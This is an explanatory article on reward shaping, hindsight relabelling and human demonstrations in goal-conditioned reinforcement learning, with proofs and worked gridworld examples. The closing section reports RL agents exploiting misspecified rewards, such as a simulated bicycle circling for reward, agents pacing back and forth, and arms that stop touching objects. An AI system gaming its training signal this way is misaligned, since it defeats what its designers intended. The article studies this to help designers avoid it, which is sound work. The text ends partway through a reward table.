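# Human demonstrations and reward shaping in goal-conditioned reinforcement learning: what they speed up and what they distort

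## Learning to reach goals, and why the learner needs help

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn a high numerical reward. In the goal-conditioned form, the agent also receives a goal at the start of each attempt, such as a point on a table where a block should end up, and one trained agent must handle any goal from a given range. Early in training the agent almost never succeeds, so it has very little to learn from. Designers usually respond by adding rewards for progress (shaping) or by supplying recordings of people doing the task (demonstrations). Both can greatly reduce the training needed, but they can also change the behaviour the agent ends up with.

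### The basic concepts, with a block and a robot arm

A simulated robot arm with a two-fingered gripper has 50 steps to move a block on a table to a target point. *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2018) introduced a set of such tasks, modelled on a real arm, the Fetch, and researchers still test on them. The agent acts 25 times a second, so an attempt, called an *episode*, lasts two seconds.

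The *state* describes the situation at one step, here mainly the positions and velocities of the gripper and the block. An *action* is what the agent does at that step, given here by three numbers for where the gripper should move and one for how far the fingers should open. A *policy* is the rule that turns states into actions. A *goal-conditioned policy* also takes the goal as input, here the three coordinates of the target, so the same state can lead to different actions under different goals.

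The agent receives a reward after every action. The *return* from a given step is the sum of all rewards from that step onwards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where each step of delay shrinks a reward by a factor γ, the *discount*. The aim of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

The simplest reward comes from a *success test*, a yes-or-no check that the goal has been reached. In the Fetch tasks, the agent gets 0 at each step when the block is within 5 cm of the target and −1 otherwise. This reward is *sparse*, meaning that it carries no information about partial progress. As Romio, da Silva and Melchiades (2026) point out in *Enabling Option Learning in Sparse Rewards with Hindsight Experience Replay*, the episode does not stop at the first success, so the arm has to bring the block to the target and keep it there. With γ = 0.98, an episode in which the block never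 arrives returns about −31.8 over its 50 steps. If the block arrives after 20 steps and stays, the return is about −16.6. *VADAR* (Saxena, Goel and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly different convention, keeping the −1 per step and adding a small bonus, for example 5, on completion.

Many algorithms in this field learn a *critic*, or Q-function, alongside the policy. The critic estimates the return that will follow if the agent takes action *a* in state *s* while pursuing goal *g*. Training moves Q(s, a, g) towards the target r + γQ(s′, a′, g), where r is the reward just received, γ is the discount factor, and a′ is the action the policy would take in the next state s′. Repeated updates spread the value of a success back, one step at a time, to the actions that led to it. The policy then shifts towards actions with high estimated returns.

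The agent learns from a *replay buffer*, a store of past transitions, each recording a state, an action, a reward and the next state. An algorithm is *off-policy* if it can learn from transitions produced by another policy, such as an earlier version of the agent's own or a person controlling the agent. Hindsight relabelling and the most common ways of using demonstrations both depend on this property.

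### Why random exploration fails

An untrained policy acts roughly at random. If random actions never pass the success test, every reward in the buffer is −1, and a critic that outputs the same number everywhere fits the data perfectly. With γ = 0.98, and if the end of an episode is treated like any other step, that number is −1/(1 − 0.98) = −50. This critic ranks no action above any other, so it gives the policy no direction in which to improve.

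*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) isolates the difficulty with a toy problem. The state is a row of *n* bits, and action *i* flips bit *i*. Each episode starts from a random row, with another random row as the goal, and lasts *n* steps. The reward is −1 at each step until the two rows match. The solution is easy to represent, since the policy only has to flip each bit that differs from the goal. But with 40 bits there are 2⁴⁰ states, about 1.1 trillion, and an episode of 40 steps visits at most 41 of them. A policy that ignores the goal therefore succeeds, on average, at most once in roughly 27 billion episodes. With 13 bits, the bound is about once in 585 episodes.

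Andrychowicz and colleagues argue that rewarding the agent for visiting unfamiliar states does not help here, because the states it visits are already diverse enough and the state space is too large to cover. They acknowledge that a reward based on the number of mismatched bits would solve the toy problem at once, but question whether anyone can write an equivalent reward for harder problems.

### Hindsight relabelling

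Their alternative needs no such reward. It is based on the observation that a failed attempt to reach one goal is a successful attempt to reach another.

1. The agent receives a target 20 cm to the left of the block and acts for 50 steps, following its current policy with some random noise added. It knocks the block 10 cm to the right.
2. The program stores all 50 transitions with the original target attached. Every reward is −1.
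3. The program picks a substitute goal out of what did happen. In the simplest version this is the block's final position.
4. It recomputes the reward of every transition against the substitute goal, with the same success test, and stores this second copy too. The transitions in which the block has come within 5 cm of its final position now carry a reward of 0.
5. The critic and the policy train on random samples from the buffer, which contain both copies.

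Substituting a different goal is legitimate because the goal affects only the agent's choice of actions, not the physics. How the block moved when the gripper hit it is valid evidence under any goal. The algorithm must be off-policy because the agent would have acted differently if it had been pursuing the substitute goal. The program must also be able to identify, for any state, a goal that the state satisfies, which is trivial when goals are block positions.

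DQN (deep Q-network), a standard algorithm that learns a critic and takes the action the critic scores highest, solved the bit-flipping task only up to 13 bits on its own and up to 50 with relabelling. Relabelling meant that at least half of the replayed episodes contained some reward other than −1, and the network could generalise from goals it had reached by accident to those it had never reached. Andrychowicz and colleagues describe this process as an implicit curriculum, because the substitute goals start as whatever a random agent happens to reach and become harder as the agent improves.

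They also tested relabelling on a simulated Fetch arm that had to push a box, slide a puck to a point out of reach, or pick up a box and hold it in the air. The learning algorithm was DDPG (Deep Deterministic Policy Gradients), which trains a critic and a separate policy network for continuous movements. It solved none of the tasks without relabelling and all of them almost perfectly with it. The choice of substitute goals mattered most for sliding, where only drawing them from later states in the same episode came close to full success. Four or eight substitutes per transition worked best. With more than eight, performance fell because too little of the original experience was left in the buffer.

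### Why relabelling is not enough for grasping

For the picking-up task, Andrychowicz and colleagues started half of the training episodes from a single recorded state in which the gripper already held the box. Without this, they could not at first train any policy for the task. Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017), in *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, left out this favourable start, and relabelling alone then failed every time. They attributed the failure to the fact that fingers moving at random almost never grasp a block and lift it. Relabelling can only substitute goals from what has already happened, so if the block has never left the table, none of the substitute goals will be in the air.

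*Null Counterfactual Factor Interactions for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Chuck, Feng and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest explanation of a second problem. Early in training, the arm mostly misses the block. Relabelling then sets the goal to where the block has been all along, so every step passes the success test and the episode enters the buffer with a perfect score. Such episodes can teach the agent to leave the block alone. That is correct when the block already sits on its target, but this rarely happens (Andrychowicz and colleagues discard such starts). Chuck and colleagues relabel only the episodes in which the arm influenced the block, and report that this cut the experience needed by up to a factor of four.

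Grasping can still be learned under a sparse reward. Andrychowicz and colleagues and Plappert and colleagues report that the pre-grasped start becomes unnecessary if some targets lie on the table and others in the air. Neither group explains why, but a plausible reason is that table targets reward the agent for pushing the block, which makes an accidental grasp more likely. Whether the agent learns to grasp depends heavily on what the untrained arm happens to do, and small changes to the task can affect this.

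Recent results point the same way, though each has a narrow base. Romio and colleagues worked with hierarchical agents, which learn several sub-policies and a rule for switching between them. Relabelling raised these agents' success rate from 0% to about 100% on moving the gripper to a point, but left it at 13% or below on pushing and pick-and-place. Ordinary agents do learn to push with relabelling, so the hierarchy explains part of the failure. Adding substitute goals that credited the gripper for arriving where the block was raised success to as much as 90% on pushing, but only 42% on pick-and-place. Saxena and colleagues tested relabelling on a multi-stage kitchen task, starting from a policy that had already learned to imitate demonstrations. The success rate stayed close to where imitation had left it, even in two variants that also gave the agent information about intermediate steps.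 They tested only one task, but it is much closer to what people want robots to do than pushing a block.

*Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (2023) argues that relabelling explores only through generalisation. It relies on skill at the goals already reached to carry the agent towards the goals it was given, and how well this works varies between domains. Plappert and colleagues raise a theoretical problem with randomness, though they had not seen it cause harm in practice. Suppose one action throws the agent into a random state and ends the episode. In hindsight that action looks perfect for reaching whichever state came up, but it is useless for reaching any state on purpose.

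### Two aids: shaping and demonstrations

A shaping reward is an extra reward for progress. The arm might earn a little whenever the block gets closer to the target, or whenever the gripper gets closer to the block, so the critic has differences in reward to learn from long before the first success. These rewards are hard to design. Andrychowicz and colleagues cite a reward for stacking one brick on another that had five terms, each needing a careful weight, and the simple distance rewards they tried on their own three tasks all failed. Nine years later, *Improving Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning via Selective Reward Stimulation* (2026) lists distances to the goal and estimated chances of reaching it as the usual ingredients, and still calls effective shaping hard to design.

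A demonstration is a recorded attempt at the task by a person or another controller, usually with the actions included. Nair and colleagues collected 100 per task by having a person steer the simulated arm in virtual reality. Because the learning algorithm is off-policy, these recordings can go straight into a replay buffer, where they supply the grasps that random movement does not. They can also train the policy directly through *behaviour cloning*, which is supervised learning on pairs of states and demonstrated actions. A cloned policy tends to go wrong in states the demonstrator never visited, which is one reason to continue with reinforcement learning afterwards. Saxena and colleagues describe cloning followed by trial and error as now standard in robotics. The demonstrator needs no knowledge of the learning system, whereas designing a good shaping reward requires understanding both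 the system and the task.

### Task reward and training reward

The *task reward* represents what the designer wants, and for goal-reaching it is usually the sparse reward based on the success test. The *training reward* is what the agent receives during training, including anything added to help it. Shaping adds to the training reward, so the two differ. Relabelling keeps the rule for computing reward but changes the mix of goals on which the agent practises. Demonstrations normally leave the reward unchanged too, but if the policy update includes a cloning term, the policy is no longer trained only to maximise return.

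Even the sparse reward does not exactly match success. With γ = 0.98, an arm that delivers the block after 10 steps in nine attempts out of ten and otherwise fails has an expected return of about −11.4 over 50 steps. An arm that always delivers it after 30 steps has a return of about −22.7. Training on this reward therefore favours the faster arm, while a designer who counts successes would choose the reliable one.

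An aid may change only the speed of learning, so that the agent reaches the same policy in fewer episodes. It may also change which policy is best. If the arm earns a point for every centimetre the block moves towards the target and loses nothing when the block moves away, rocking the block back and forth can earn more than delivering it. Finally, an aid may change which policy training finds, even when the best policy stays the same. Training adjusts a network step by step from limited experience, and it can settle on a policy that works well enough or on one that does not work at all. In some of their runs with distance rewards, Andrychowicz and colleagues saw the arm learn not to touch the box, since clumsy pushes reduced its reward. Plappert and colleagues describe a milder case in tasks where a robotic hand turns an object. A good strategy may be to grip the object first and then rotate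 it, but a reward for closeness to the goal steers the policy towards rotating straight away.

These effects need different kinds of evidence. Learning curves show speed. A proof can show in general whether an aid changes the best policy, and an exact calculation can show it for a small gridworld. Finding out which policy training has reached requires examining the final behaviour, for which the success rate is a coarse measure. For example, two arms can each deliver the block 95 times in 100 while one drags it across the table and the other lifts it.

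## Shaping rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

If a reward gives a robot arm more for rocking a block back and forth than for delivering it, the natural fix is to subtract, when the block moves back, the reward the arm received for moving it forward. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) turned this fix into a theorem in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, and most formal work on shaping still builds on it.

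The designer writes down a *potential* Φ, a number for each state that estimates how promising the state is. Whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives, on top of the task reward,

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng and colleagues proved that the task reward plus F has the same optimal policies (those with the highest expected return) as the task reward alone. This holds for any Φ, even a crude or wrong one. They also traced some well-known failures of shaping, such as a simulated bicycle that rode in circles, to shaping rewards that did not have the form of F. According to *Reward Shaping*, a set of course notes updated in 2025, Porteus had proved a similar result in 1975.

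### The proof

Let Q*(s, a) be the return that follows action a in state s if the agent acts as well as possible from then on. It satisfies the Bellman equation, in which E averages over the possible next states and R is the task reward:

Q*(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q*(s′, a′)]

Subtract Φ(s) from both sides. Inside the average, add γΦ(s′) and take it away again:

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

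The two potentials next to R are the shaping reward F. Writing Q̂ for Q* − Φ gives

Q̂(s, a) = E[R + F + γ max Q̂(s′, a′)]

This is the Bellman equation of the shaped task. When γ is below 1, it has only one solution, so Q̂ is the optimal Q-function of the shaped task. Shaping subtracts Φ(s) from the value of every action in state s, so the best action stays the same.

In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on the 1999 paper, Klassen (2016) points out that the same identity holds for every policy, not just the optimal one. A policy that falls 0.05 short of the best possible return from some state also falls 0.05 short under the shaped reward, so near-optimal policies remain near-optimal.

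The discounted shaping rewards along a path are γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), then γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and so on. In their sum, every potential after Φ(s₀) cancels, which leaves only −Φ(s₀). The agent cannot change where it started, so it cannot earn more shaping reward in total by choosing a different route.

Without discounting (γ = 1), the proof needs extra conditions. According to Klassen, there must be an end state that the agent can never leave, that yields no further reward, that every policy eventually reaches, and that has a potential of zero.

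### A four-cell corridor

Cells 1 to 4 run from left to right, and cell 4 is the goal. The agent steps left or right and receives a reward of 1 on entering the goal, which ends the episode. The discount is 0.9, and the potential of each cell is minus its distance to the goal.

| Cell | Φ | Right, unshaped | Left, unshaped | Right, shaped | Left, shaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | 0.81 | 0.729 | 3.81 | 3.729 |
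| 2 | −2 | 0.9 | 0.729 | 2.9 | 2.729 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | 0.81 | 2 | 1.81 |

In cell 2, a step to the right earns a shaping reward of 0.9 × (−1) + 2 = 1.1. Adding the discounted shaped value of cell 3, which is 2 before discounting, gives 1.1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.9. A step to the left earns −0.7, and the same calculation gives −0.7 + 0.9 × 3.81 = 2.729. Shaping raises both values by 2, so the gap between them stays at 0.171.

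An agent that paces between cells 2 and 1 forever receives shaping rewards that alternate between −0.7 and 1.2, with a discounted sum of 2. Walking to the goal earns 2.9, which is 0.9 more. The difference is the same without shaping, where pacing earns 0 and walking to the goal earns 0.9.

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) describes the guarantee as meaning that no cycle of states yields a net benefit from shaping. With discounting and negative potentials, a cycle can still collect positive shaping reward. A round trip from cell 2 to cell 1 and back collects −0.7 + 0.9 × 1.2 = 0.38. But the trip takes two steps, which discounts the 2.9 available from cell 2 to 2.349. The total is 2.729, less than the 2.9 the agent would have received by going right at once.

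### What the necessity half claims

The theorem also has a converse. Ng and colleagues state that any added reward without the potential form "may yield suboptimal policies unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP" (Markov decision process, the formal description of a task by its states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards). A lecturer at Brown University (2024) explains that for any such reward, there is some task in which an agent can exploit it. This leaves open whether an agent can exploit the reward in the task at hand.

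Suppose the agent in the corridor gets a bonus of 0.1 for every step to the right and no penalty for steps to the left. No potential produces this reward, yet the best policy stays the same. From cell 3, entering the goal earns 1.1, while pacing between cells 2 and 3 for ever earns only about 0.47. If the bonus is raised to 0.3, pacing earns more than entering the goal, 1.42 against 1.3. It also earns more if the bonus stays at 0.1 but the discount is raised to 0.99, 4.97 against 1.1. A designer who knows the task completely can therefore use shaping rewards that the theorem does not cover. A designer who does not know the transitions in advance, as is usual in robotics, cannot be sure that such rewards leave the best policy unchanged.

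*Reward Shaping* notes that the original converse relies on a strong assumption about the transitions a task allows, and that Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, reached a similar converse from weaker assumptions. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the 1999 result by characterising all the reward transformations that preserve the optimal policies. Ng and colleagues had already allowed one of these, multiplying every reward by the same positive number.

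### Potentials for many goals

In a goal-conditioned task, the potential has to depend on the goal as well as the state, since a block 5 cm from one target may be 40 cm from another. The shaping reward becomes γΦ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g). The goal stays fixed throughout an episode, so each goal defines its own task and the proof applies to each separately.

When hindsight relabelling substitutes a new goal, the program has to recompute the shaping reward with that goal in both potential terms, just as it recomputes the success test. A stored shaping reward would still subtract the potential for the original goal. Because original goals vary between episodes, the resulting errors would differ between actions and could change their ranking.

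The simplest potential is the negative of the straight-line distance to the goal, but it misleads the agent wherever the route is not straight. Steccanella and Jonsson (2022), in *State Representation Learning for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, learn a better distance from recorded trajectories. If two states are ten steps apart in a recording, the agent needs at most ten actions to get from the first to the second. A network maps states to points whose distances are as close as possible to the recorded step counts without exceeding them. These distances approximate the smallest number of actions between any two states, and the negative of the learned distance to the goal is then the potential.

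Their distance is symmetric, so the way there and the way back count as equally long. That is false for a block near the edge of a table, which takes one push to knock off and may be impossible to put back. By the theorem, this error cannot change the best policy, but it can misdirect early exploration.

### Where the speed comes from

If all Q-values start at zero, an agent trained in the corridor on the task reward alone learns nothing until it first reaches the goal. With shaping, trying each action once in cell 2 is informative, because moving right earns 1.1 and moving left earns −0.7.

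The ideal potential would be V*, the optimal return from each state. In the corridor, its values are 0.81, 0.9 and 1, with 0 at the goal. Every step to the right then earns 0, and a step to the left from cell 2 earns −0.171, which is the full loss in return from that mistake. Because the agent receives this penalty immediately, it only has to look one step ahead. Nobody knows V* before solving the task, but as Klassen notes, this suggests designing potentials as rough estimates of it.

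Ng and colleagues tested a distance-based potential in a square gridworld with the start and the goal in opposite corners. Each step gave a reward of −1, with no discounting. A move went in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise, so a step towards the goal made about 0.8 cells of progress. They therefore estimated the number of steps to the goal as the Manhattan distance (horizontal plus vertical cells) divided by 0.8, and used minus that number as the potential. They also tried half that potential. Both shortened learning, but the full estimate shortened it more.

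In a harder grid, the agent had to pick up four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The potential was −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5, where t is a rough estimate of the steps needed and n is the number of flags already collected. Each flag raises the potential by 0.2t, from −0.9t at the start to −0.1t after all four. The experiment compared this potential with one based on a more finely tuned estimate. The 1999 experiments are small and use tables of Q-values, but they show how a designer can turn vague knowledge of distances and subgoals into a shaping reward that leaves the best policy unchanged.

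Wiewiora explained what this kind of shaping does inside the learner. Take two agents that use Q-learning, in which the update target is r + γ max Q(s′, a′). Agent A receives the shaping reward and starts from some table Q₀. Agent B receives no shaping and starts from Q₀ + Φ. Give both the same first experience. The error that A corrects is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q₀(s′, a′) − Q₀(s, a)

and the error that B corrects is

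r + γ max (Q₀(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)) − Q₀(s, a) − Φ(s)

The two expressions are equal, so both tables change by the same amount. By induction, this holds for every later experience, so B's Q-value for each action in a state s always exceeds A's by Φ(s). If the agents choose actions by comparing Q-values within a state, as almost all do, they behave identically.

Potential-based shaping with a fixed potential is therefore a way of choosing the initial Q-values. Wiewiora concluded that tabular learners might as well initialize their Q-values to Φ and leave the reward unchanged. He also warned, based on earlier results, that an agent whose initial Q-values are below the true ones may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to reach the goal even once. In a deterministic task, starting with Q-values that are too high keeps this time polynomial. A bad potential can therefore slow learning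 greatly.

Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, show that shaping can fail even with the perfect potential, Φ = V*. Their agent had to cross a 25-by-25 grid from corner to corner. When all Q-values started at 1 or at −1, it had not converged after 100,000 steps. When they started at 0, it learned quickly but took much longer to settle, and moving the starting value 0.01 away from zero removed that delay. With this potential, correct actions earn 0 and wrong ones earn slightly less. If every estimate starts at 1, the agent has to try everything before the correct actions stand out. If every estimate starts at −1, the first mediocre action it tries looks like an improvement, so the agent keeps repeating it.

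They show that when all estimates start at the same value Q₀, one update raises an action's estimate only if its shaped reward exceeds (1 − γ)Q₀. Ideally, only steps towards the goal meet this condition. With the corridor potential and Q₀ = 0, standing still in cell 2 also meets it, since it earns 0.9 × (−2) + 2 = 0.2. In a longer corridor, so does a step away from the goal once the agent is more than nine cells from it.

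Adding 3 to every potential except the goal's fixes this, but entering the goal then earns 1 − 2 = −1, so the agent's first success lowers its estimate of that step's value. Potentials of 0, 0.3 and 0.6 give every reward the right sign. Steps to the right earn 0.27, 0.24 and 0.4, standing still never earns more than 0, and steps back earn negative rewards. This agrees with the bounds that Müller and Kudenko derive, under which the potential should stay between the ordinary reward and the goal reward when Q-values start at zero. All of these potentials lead to the same best policy and differ only in how fast an agent is likely to find it.

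### Episodes that end

The cancellation along a path assumes that the path never ends or that its last potential is zero. Otherwise, as Grześ (2017) showed in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, an episode that stops after T steps in state s_T has a shaped return equal to the task return plus γ^T Φ(s_T) minus Φ(s₀). The starting potential is the same for every policy, but the final state depends on the agent's actions, so the final potential can change which policy is best.

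In Grześ's counterexample, the agent chooses between two terminal states. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a state with potential 0, entering them gives shaped rewards of 1000γ and 100 + 10γ. The agent therefore prefers the state with no reward whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1, which includes the discounts people use in practice. Grześ's earlier proposal, to set the shaping reward of the final transition to zero, does not solve the problem, because the same imbalance can occur one step earlier. The potential of the final state has to be zero, but the same state can keep its ordinary potential in episodes that pass through it.

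Grześ stresses that a fixed step limit also creates terminal states, since an episode may stop anywhere. This matters most for short tasks. With γ = 0.98, the return still includes 36% of the final potential after 50 steps, but only about 0.004% after 500.

Suppose the arm has to slide a puck to a target, and the potential is minus the distance in centimetres. A bold strike lands on the target after 20 steps half of the time and otherwise sends the puck 100 cm past it. A cautious strike always stops 10 cm short. Under the task reward of −1 per step until success, the bold strike returns about −24.2 on average and the cautious one −31.8. The leftover potential lowers the bold strike's return by another 18.2 and the cautious one's by only 3.6, giving totals of −42.4 and −35.4. The best policy is now the cautious one, which never succeeds, even though the shaping reward has the form γΦ(s′) −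 Φ(s) at every step. Measuring the distance in metres would shrink the leftover a hundredfold, so the order would not flip here, but the error would remain.

Whether the condition applies also depends on how the learner treats the time limit. Grześ's equation assumes that the value of the last state is zero. Some goal-conditioned learners instead treat the fiftieth step like any other and estimate the return as if the episode continued. The potentials then cancel as in an endless task, so the last one need not be zero. The guarantee breaks if the designer sets the last potential to zero but the critic estimates returns past the limit, or if the last potential is nonzero and the critic stops at the limit.

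Müller and Kudenko point to a related problem with adding a constant c to every reward. In an endless task this leaves the best policy unchanged, because it equals shaping with the constant potential c/(γ − 1). In a task that can end, the potential has to be zero at a terminal state, and a plain constant ignores this. If the corridor agent gets an extra 0.2 per step, staying out of the goal forever earns a discounted return of 2, while entering the goal from cell 3 earns 1.2 and ends the episode. The Fetch tasks avoid this particular problem because every episode lasts 50 steps whatever the arm does.

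### Potentials that change, and potentials for actions

The 1999 proof assumes that Φ stays fixed, but a potential learned during training changes. In *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, Devlin and Kudenko (2012) showed that the best policy still stays the same if the program evaluates each state's potential when the agent arrives there. The shaping reward is then γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t), where t is when the agent arrived in s and t′ is when it arrived in s′. The intermediate potentials again cancel in the discounted sum, leaving only the potential of the starting state at the starting time. They demonstrated this with random potentials that never converged.

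Wiewiora's equivalence fails when the potential changes during learning, because no initial table of action values can account for later potentials. Devlin and Kudenko show that the estimates of two actions in the same state can be offset by different amounts if the potential changes between their updates. They argue that for a single agent this affects only exploration, and that the estimates will eventually rank the actions correctly if the usual conditions for convergence hold, including that every action is tried in every state infinitely often.

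A designer may also want to give advice about actions, such as "close the gripper here", instead of scoring states. The potential then becomes Φ(s, a), and the offset is no longer the same for every action in a state. Suppose the potential in cell 2 of the corridor is 0.5 for right and 0 for left. The shaped values are 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 for right and 0.729 for left, so an agent that picks the higher value goes left, even though right is both the advised action and the better one. The agent has to add Φ(s, a) back before choosing, which restores the original values of 0.9 for right and 0.729 for left.

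### A conversion of arbitrary advice that failed

Most people find it easier to reward an action than to invent a potential function. In 2015 Harutyunyan and colleagues published a method meant to turn any advice reward into potential-based form. The agent learned a second value function Φ(s, a) alongside its Q-values, trained on the negative of the advice reward, and used it as a changing, action-dependent potential. They claimed that if Φ started at zero everywhere, the agent could act on its shaped Q-values without correction and still find the best policy.

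*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020), which Harutyunyan co-authored, showed that the claim is false. The 2015 proof subtracted the initial potential from the shaped values, which is correct only for the first state and action. After that, the offset is the current potential Φ_t(s, a), which is no longer zero and differs between actions.

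The failure follows from how the method builds Φ. Once Φ has converged, it satisfies Φ(s, a) = −(advice) + γΦ(s′, a′) on average, so the shaping reward, γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), equals the advice on average. The agent then trains on the task reward plus the raw advice, which the method was meant to avoid.

Behboudian and colleagues tested this in a two-by-two grid with a reward of 1 at the goal and advice that gave 1 for every move away from it. Over 50 runs the uncorrected method did not converge to the shortest path, and raising the initial exploration rate from 0.1 to 0.3 or 0.5 made no difference. The original experiments, in a 20-by-20 grid and a pole-balancing task, could not test policy invariance because they used only good advice, with which biased and unbiased learners both end up doing well.

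Adding the current potential back when choosing actions restored the original best policy, but the corrected agent learned more slowly than an agent with no advice, even when the advice was good. Positive advice makes the potential Φ negative, and increasingly so during training, so the correction penalizes advised actions more than the earlier shaping rewards had allowed for. Behboudian and colleagues proposed leaving the reward unchanged and biasing only the choice of actions, with a weight that decays to zero.

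### Potentials learned from data and from vision-language models

Most recent work on potentials is about obtaining Φ without an expert. Researchers have derived potentials from demonstrations, from logical formulas, and from automata that list subgoals in order. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) uses a vision-language model, which takes images and text and produces text.

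The program samples pairs of camera images from the agent's own experience and gives them to the model with a one-sentence description of the goal, and the model labels which image shows more progress. A second, smaller network learns a score that agrees with these labels. A sigmoid function maps the score to between 0 and 1, and the program multiplies the result by 0.9 to get the potential. This keeps the potential below the goal reward of 1, in line with their 2025 bounds. The potential of terminal states is 0. As new labels arrive, the program retrains the smaller network and recomputes every shaping reward in the replay buffer.

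The experiments used small open models. Ovis2, with 16 billion parameters, was used for four tasks in Meta-World, a simulated tabletop with a robot arm, and Qwen3-VL, with 8 billion, for three tasks in Franka Kitchen, a simulated kitchen. The comparison method added the learned score directly to the sparse reward. Performance was measured by discounted sparse return instead of success rate, because the return is also lower when a policy succeeds slowly. Always picking the same image would be right 49.5% of the time.

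| Task | Correct labels | Score used as a potential | Score used as a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microwave | 75.3% | Faster than sparse reward | Similar gain |
| Top burner | 70.2% | Faster than sparse reward | Interfered with learning |
| Light switch | 60.4% | Faster than sparse reward | Interfered with learning |
| Button press | 59.4% | Faster than sparse reward and than a hand-written dense reward | Interfered with learning |
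| Window open | 54.7% | Faster than sparse reward | Similar gain |
| Door open | 48.5% | Slightly better than sparse reward | Fell below sparse reward |
| Drawer open | 47.7% | Slightly better than sparse reward | Fell below sparse reward |

The Meta-World labels were poor because Ovis2 chose whichever image came second in at least 80% of comparisons. The theorem predicts the pattern in the two right-hand columns. An error slows learning if it is in the potential, but it can change what the agent learns to do if it is in the reward.

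To isolate the effect of accuracy, Müller and Kudenko replaced the model with a program that knew the true distances and flipped a fixed share of its answers. They ran each setting 20 times on the door-opening task. Learning was clearly faster at accuracies of about 60% and above. Below 50%, agents tended to do worse than the unshaped agent early on, but they recovered, and even when every answer was wrong they eventually learned to earn the sparse reward. They also ended up ahead of the unshaped agent, perhaps because being pushed in any direction explores better than moving randomly.

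The evidence is limited because the main comparisons rest on five runs per configuration, and the sparse baseline depends heavily on chance, since a run that never reaches the goal scores zero throughout. Learning with the potential was slower and less reliable in the kitchen than on the tabletop, even though the vision-language model's labels were most accurate in the kitchen. Label quality was therefore not the only factor limiting learning.

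### The best policy and the policy that training finds

The theorem compares the exact returns of policies and doesn't determine which policy training will find. On the 25-by-25 grid, training from poor starting values failed to find the best path, even with a perfect potential and a table instead of a network.

A neural network cannot store a separate value for every state and action, so its estimates contain errors that spread between similar states. In cell 2 of the corridor, the gap between the values of going right and going left is 0.171 with or without shaping. Without shaping, the gap is 19% of the value of going right, and with the minus-distance potential it is 6%. If a network's errors grow with the size of the numbers it has to fit, as they often do, the minus-distance potential makes the better action harder to identify. A potential close to V* makes it easier, because the large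 values shrink towards zero while the gap stays the same. Wiewiora left open how his equivalence carries over to continuous states. He suggested that shaping might help most there, since a potential can use information that the agent's representation of the state lacks.

The lecturer at Brown University concedes that a terrible potential function can slow convergence and waste exploration, but says the damage is limited because the optimal policy stays the same. That is right if training continues for long enough, but a run of fixed length may end too early.

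## Shaping rewards that change which behaviour is best

Designers often reward progress without using a potential. A bonus for each step in the right direction is easier to write, and some designers replace the success test with a measure of distance. The invariance theorem does not cover such rewards, so the result can be a *misspecified reward*, a training reward whose best policy is not a best policy for the task reward.

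In the documented failures, agents collected the same reward repeatedly, met a subgoal in a way the designer had not foreseen, stopped touching the object, or stayed just short of the goal. Some of these behaviours were the best available under the training reward. In other cases, a better policy existed but training settled on a worse one. Better exploration can help an agent find the better policy, but it does not help with a misspecified reward.

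### Rewards that an agent can collect in a loop

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. They report, in a passage Klassen quotes, that the agent circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

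Suppose the agent earns a point for every metre it moves closer to a distant goal and loses nothing when it moves away. One lap of a circle with a radius of 30 m brings it 60 m closer and takes it 60 m back, so the lap earns 60 points for about 188 m of riding. Riding straight at the goal earns 188 points over the same distance, but the points stop on arrival. If the goal is 1,000 m away, the circling agent's total passes the direct agent's after about 3.1 km and keeps growing.

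Whether circling is then the best policy depends on how heavily the agent discounts future reward. If it discounts heavily, the next few metres matter most, and over that distance a straight line earns about three times as much as circling. Randløv and Alstrøm wrote that their reward function rewarded the circling, which does not mean that no other policy earned more. The agent may also have circled because it had to stay upright and a steady turn was easier to learn than a straight course.

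Klassen shows the same fault in a row of four states leading to a goal worth 100. Each move has a reward of −1, and rewards are not discounted. If every move toward the goal earns an extra 3, a step forward and a step back together earn 1, so pacing back and forth eventually earns more than reaching the goal, as in the corridor with a bonus of 0.3.

### A subgoal met in the wrong way

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated arm with a three-fingered hand to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another one. An episode lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. The success test alone taught the arm nothing, because random movement almost never produces a grasp followed by a stack. They therefore rewarded the stages in between. In the most complete version, the arm received the reward from the highest row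 of this table that applied, at every step:

| Situation | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| The brick sits on the other brick | 1 |
| The brick is at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25, plus up to 0.25 more as it nears its place on the other brick |
| The fingertips are close to the brick | 0.125 |
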